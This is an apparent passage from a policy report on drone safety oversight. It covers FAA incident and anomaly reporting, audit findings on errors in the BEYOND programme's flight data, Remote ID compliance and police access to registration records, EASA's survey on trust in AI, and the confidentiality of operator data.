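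A second form covers anomalies. An operator sends it when a drone leaves its operating boundaries, or when something unusual calls for a response but does not count as an accident, incident or occurrence. The delivery drone's diversion around the helicopter could easily count as an anomaly.

The FAA has used the two forms to calculate how often flights go wrong, find the most common problems and compare safeguards. It also uses the monthly data to judge whether an operation could safely expand to other areas. Companies that supply traffic data use a third form to report whether their services met the standard they had promised. The FAA had not yet collected any of these when it made the filing.

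The agency expected monthly reports from only about 15 operators, and about five anomaly reports a year from each. Since there are more than 1,000 waivers, most waiver holders probably send no monthly report.

An inspector can see from monthly totals that an operator's diversions have doubled, but would have to ask the operator for records of the individual flights to learn whether the extra ones happened at dusk, near one hospital or under one supervisor.

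### Errors in the flight data

The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the FAA's BVLOS programmes in June 2025. One of them, BEYOND, lets state, local and tribal governments try out BVLOS flights with drone companies. Its first phase included 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them BVLOS, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) gives totals of over 66,000 and over 44,000 from the same audit, perhaps for an earlier cut-off date.

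According to both accounts, fewer than 763 of the BVLOS flights, or about 2%, had no visual observer, a person posted to watch the sky for other aircraft. This greatly limits the evidence the flights provide about automation. If an observer was ready to warn of a helicopter, a flight without a collision is weak evidence that the drone would have detected the helicopter by itself.

Even the 2% figure is uncertain. The FAA's data showed that one operator had used observers on its BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors it had not. The FAA and the programme participant had different flight totals for another operator. Unmanned Airspace reported that the auditors also found several operators listed under the wrong programme.

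Two participants flew 95% of BEYOND's BVLOS flights, according to McNabb. A programme-wide average therefore mainly reflects those two and could mask a problem at one of the smaller participants.

The FAA entered some of the data by hand and did not combine the records from its different offices. The inspector general recommended a single searchable database, better checks on the data, and clearer explanations to participants of how the FAA uses their information. The FAA agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026.

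Auditors had raised similar concerns for years:

- In 2016, the inspector general's office criticised the FAA for having no process that directed its oversight towards the riskiest drone flights, in DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).
- An earlier GAO review found that the FAA fully followed only two of five principles for managing drone safety risks, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. One difficulty was that radar often misses small drones.
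- In 2022, DOT OIG found that problems with planning and data requirements had held back BEYOND's predecessor.

The FAA has made clearer progress with approvals. It approved 1,229 BVLOS operations in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023. McNabb reports that the average time needed to certify a drone delivery company as an air carrier fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. Faster approvals make good flight data more important, because errors in it can affect many more operations.

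### Ten incidents

Suppose two delivery companies each report ten incidents in a year. Company A made 2,000 flights and company B made 50,000. Company B also installed new software during the year:

| Flights | Incidents | Number of flights | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 2,000 | One in 200 |
| Company B, whole year | 10 | 50,000 | One in 5,000 |
| Company B, old software | 2 | 40,000 | One in 20,000 |
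| Company B, new software | 8 | 10,000 | One in 1,250 |

Company A had incidents 25 times as often as company B, despite the equal counts. The software versions also show that incidents at company B became 16 times as frequent after the update. An authority with only the yearly total would have no reason to ask about the increase. A monthly total would also mix the two versions if the update came mid-month.

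The comparison also assumes that both companies report every incident. If company A's supervisors reported only one incident in four, its true rate would be one in 50. An authority that punished companies for high numbers could give supervisors a reason to report even fewer.

The British and Australian figures also lack flight totals. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the AAIB's estimate of lost drones without the number of flights. The ATSB knows how many drones crashed at Docklands and in Sydney, but to estimate the risk of drone shows in general, it would also need the number of drones that flew in shows that ended safely.

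### How many drones broadcast Remote ID

Radio receivers on the ground can provide flight data that do not come from the operator. For ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), researchers placed seven Remote ID receivers in Daytona Beach, Florida, and in Indianapolis, Fishers, Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the receivers picked up more than 3,200 drones on about 6,300 flights.

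Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of a receiver, and almost all from within ten miles. The company that supplied the receivers estimated their usual range at about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the countryside. Buildings, terrain and radio interference can shorten that range, so a receiver near the hospital might lose the delivery drone's signal before the drone reached its alternate site.

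The signal also does not mark where one flight ends and the next begins. The researchers counted a new flight only after a gap of at least 20 minutes. This suits a hobbyist who lands to change a battery, but if a parcel drone made 12 delivery flights with ten minutes between them, they would count as one. An authority that used this method to calculate a delivery company's incidents per flight would then get a rate 12 times too high.

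Because the receivers detect only drones that broadcast, they cannot show how many drones fail to. Other sources give some idea of compliance, but each measured something different:

| Source | What it counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkySafe | US flights it tracked that were broadcasting Remote ID | From August 2023 | 7.5% at first |
| FAA, in ASSURE's study | Registrations under Part 107 that list Remote ID | April 2025 | 50% of 415,095 |
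| FAA, in ASSURE's study | Recreational registrations that list Remote ID | April 2025 | 31% of 456,169 |
| Rupprecht Law | Drones from four makers on the FAA's Part 47 aircraft register | Undated | 62% appeared not to comply |

The first figure, which Jordan published for SkySafe, is the only one based on flights, but it is out of date. Tracking began a month before operators had to comply, and the FAA then delayed enforcing the rule until March 2024. SkySafe sells drone-detection services, so it benefits if customers think Remote ID misses many drones.

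A registration that lists Remote ID does not prove that the equipment works or that the drone still flies. An owner may also have fitted a transmitter without updating the registration. Rupprecht Law chose the four makers because it often deals with their drones, so its result cannot be generalized to the whole register.

None of these figures gives the share of flights that comply with Remote ID rules today. An authority could measure that share at one site by tracking drones with both radar and Remote ID receivers. If the radar tracked 200 drones within the receivers' range and 150 of them were broadcasting, compliance there would be 75%. Repeating the test in several towns would give a far better estimate than the registration figures.

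A follow-up study ran from November 2024 to December 2025 and used some sensors that receive both Remote ID and ADS-B. These sensors can show when a drone and a crewed aircraft come close, even if neither operator reports it. According to ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, most of the drones flew low, slowly and close to their operators, but a significant share flew above the heights that the FAA can approve near airports without further safety analysis. Some of these flights may have had separate permission.

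Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reported that drones made by DJI, a Chinese company best known for camera drones, accounted for more than 96% of the operations in this research. Authorities should therefore be careful about applying the results to automated parcel drones that fly many miles from their supervisors.

### From a signal to the operator

A police officer who receives a hobby drone's Remote ID signal can often walk to the person flying it. A delivery drone's supervisor may be in another state, so the officer needs to match the drone's serial number to its registration record, which is not public.

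At the start of 2024, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for this information. Those agents covered the whole country and also helped with investigations into crimes such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024). All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this with the auditors considered it a significant delay, with good reason, since most of the flights in ASSURE's study lasted less than 35 minutes.

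The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted also had little knowledge of Remote ID, and one local agency thought it could be useful but did not know how to use it. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, so the results may not reflect police forces across the country.

The FAA has since built DiSCVR, a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration and flight authorisation faster, according to a status page for GAO's *Drones* (2024). Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it. The Justice Department decided not to take part and has no direct access.

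In March 2026, FAA officials also showed police at a conference in Virginia how to look up registration data with an app. GAO then closed its recommendation that the FAA help police use Remote ID. But a demonstration does not prove that an officer on patrol can find an operator. The FAA could test this by flying a drone over ten towns without warning the local police, then timing how long officers take to identify the operator. GAO's recommendation that Homeland Security plan its own Remote ID app remains open, although the department had expected to finish by August 2025.

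The FAA was also giving about 6,000 of its safety inspectors and technicians access to the registration database. An inspector who received a complaint about the delivery drone could then identify the company without waiting for one of the 25 agents.

Stored signals can help investigators even when nobody reaches the operator in time. The ASSURE researchers' receivers recorded the flight path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, so investigators could have traced the end of its flight without recovering the drone.

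### EASA's survey on trust in AI

EASA surveyed aviation professionals on the ethics of AI and received 231 responses. Participants read eight hypothetical examples of AI in aviation and rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of each. The average rating was 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one example. Most wanted strong regulation and oversight from EASA and national authorities.

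The survey gives EASA a useful list of worries, including the loss of human skills and uncertainty about who is accountable, but it is weak evidence of what people would do at work. A supervisor who rates AI 3 out of 7 in a questionnaire may still accept every diversion after a hundred safe ones. In the transparency experiments, too, people's opinions of a display poorly predicted how well they used it.

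Trust is also useful only when the system is reliable. If supervisors' trust ratings rose from 4 to 6 after an update that made the drone worse at recognising people, the operation would have become more dangerous. To measure safe use, an authority would need to know how many good diversions supervisors accept and how many bad ones they stop.

Authorities may not have enough staff to regulate drones, even where regulation has support. The inspector general counted 190 BVLOS waivers in October 2024, according to McNabb, and GAO counted more than 1,000 by December 2025. If the two counts are comparable and the number of inspectors stayed the same, each inspector would have more than five times as many waivers to oversee. Staff turnover adds to the problem. Seven of BEYOND's eight lead participants had a change of FAA programme manager, and each new manager had to learn how the participant's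 drones and flights worked.

### Cost, confidentiality and access

The FAA's present forms take fairly little time to complete, though operators worry about how long reporting takes. The FAA allows an hour for each monthly or anomaly report, so an operator that files 12 monthly reports and five anomaly reports would spend about 17 hours a year on them. Reporting is this quick mainly because the FAA accepts totals. Typing in every flight by hand would take a busy delivery company far longer.

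Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A competitor could learn from a full list of flights where a company's customers live and how quickly its business is growing. The FAA lets only authorised staff in its drone integration office open the participants' folders. Other FAA offices can generally ask for the data only after that office has removed the operators' names, except for information that a waiver, authorisation or exemption requires. If a member of the public requests the records, the company can object before their release, and the FAA gives it at least ten days' notice if it plans to release them anyway.

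These protections are reasonable for the public and for researchers, who can study incident rates without company names. They make less sense for inspectors, who cannot visit an unnamed operator even if they learn that it has eight times as many diversions as the others. The inspectors responsible for an operator should see its name, its flight totals and its software versions, while the FAA publishes combined rates that identify nobody.

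They should also be able to check the reports against the company's original records. The auditors discovered the mistake about visual observers by asking the operator. An inspector could similarly ask for the logs from a random sample of flights, which would cost the company much less than sending every log to the FAA.

Confidentiality also affects whether some data exist. An association of small-aircraft pilots told GAO that pilots feared the FAA or police would use ADS-B to catch them breaking noise rules. If a pilot does not install the equipment for that reason, a drone that relies on ADS-B cannot detect the aircraft. A clear legal limit on using these signals in minor noise cases might persuade more pilots to broadcast, and the authority would lose little because it gets no evidence from aircraft that do not broadcast.
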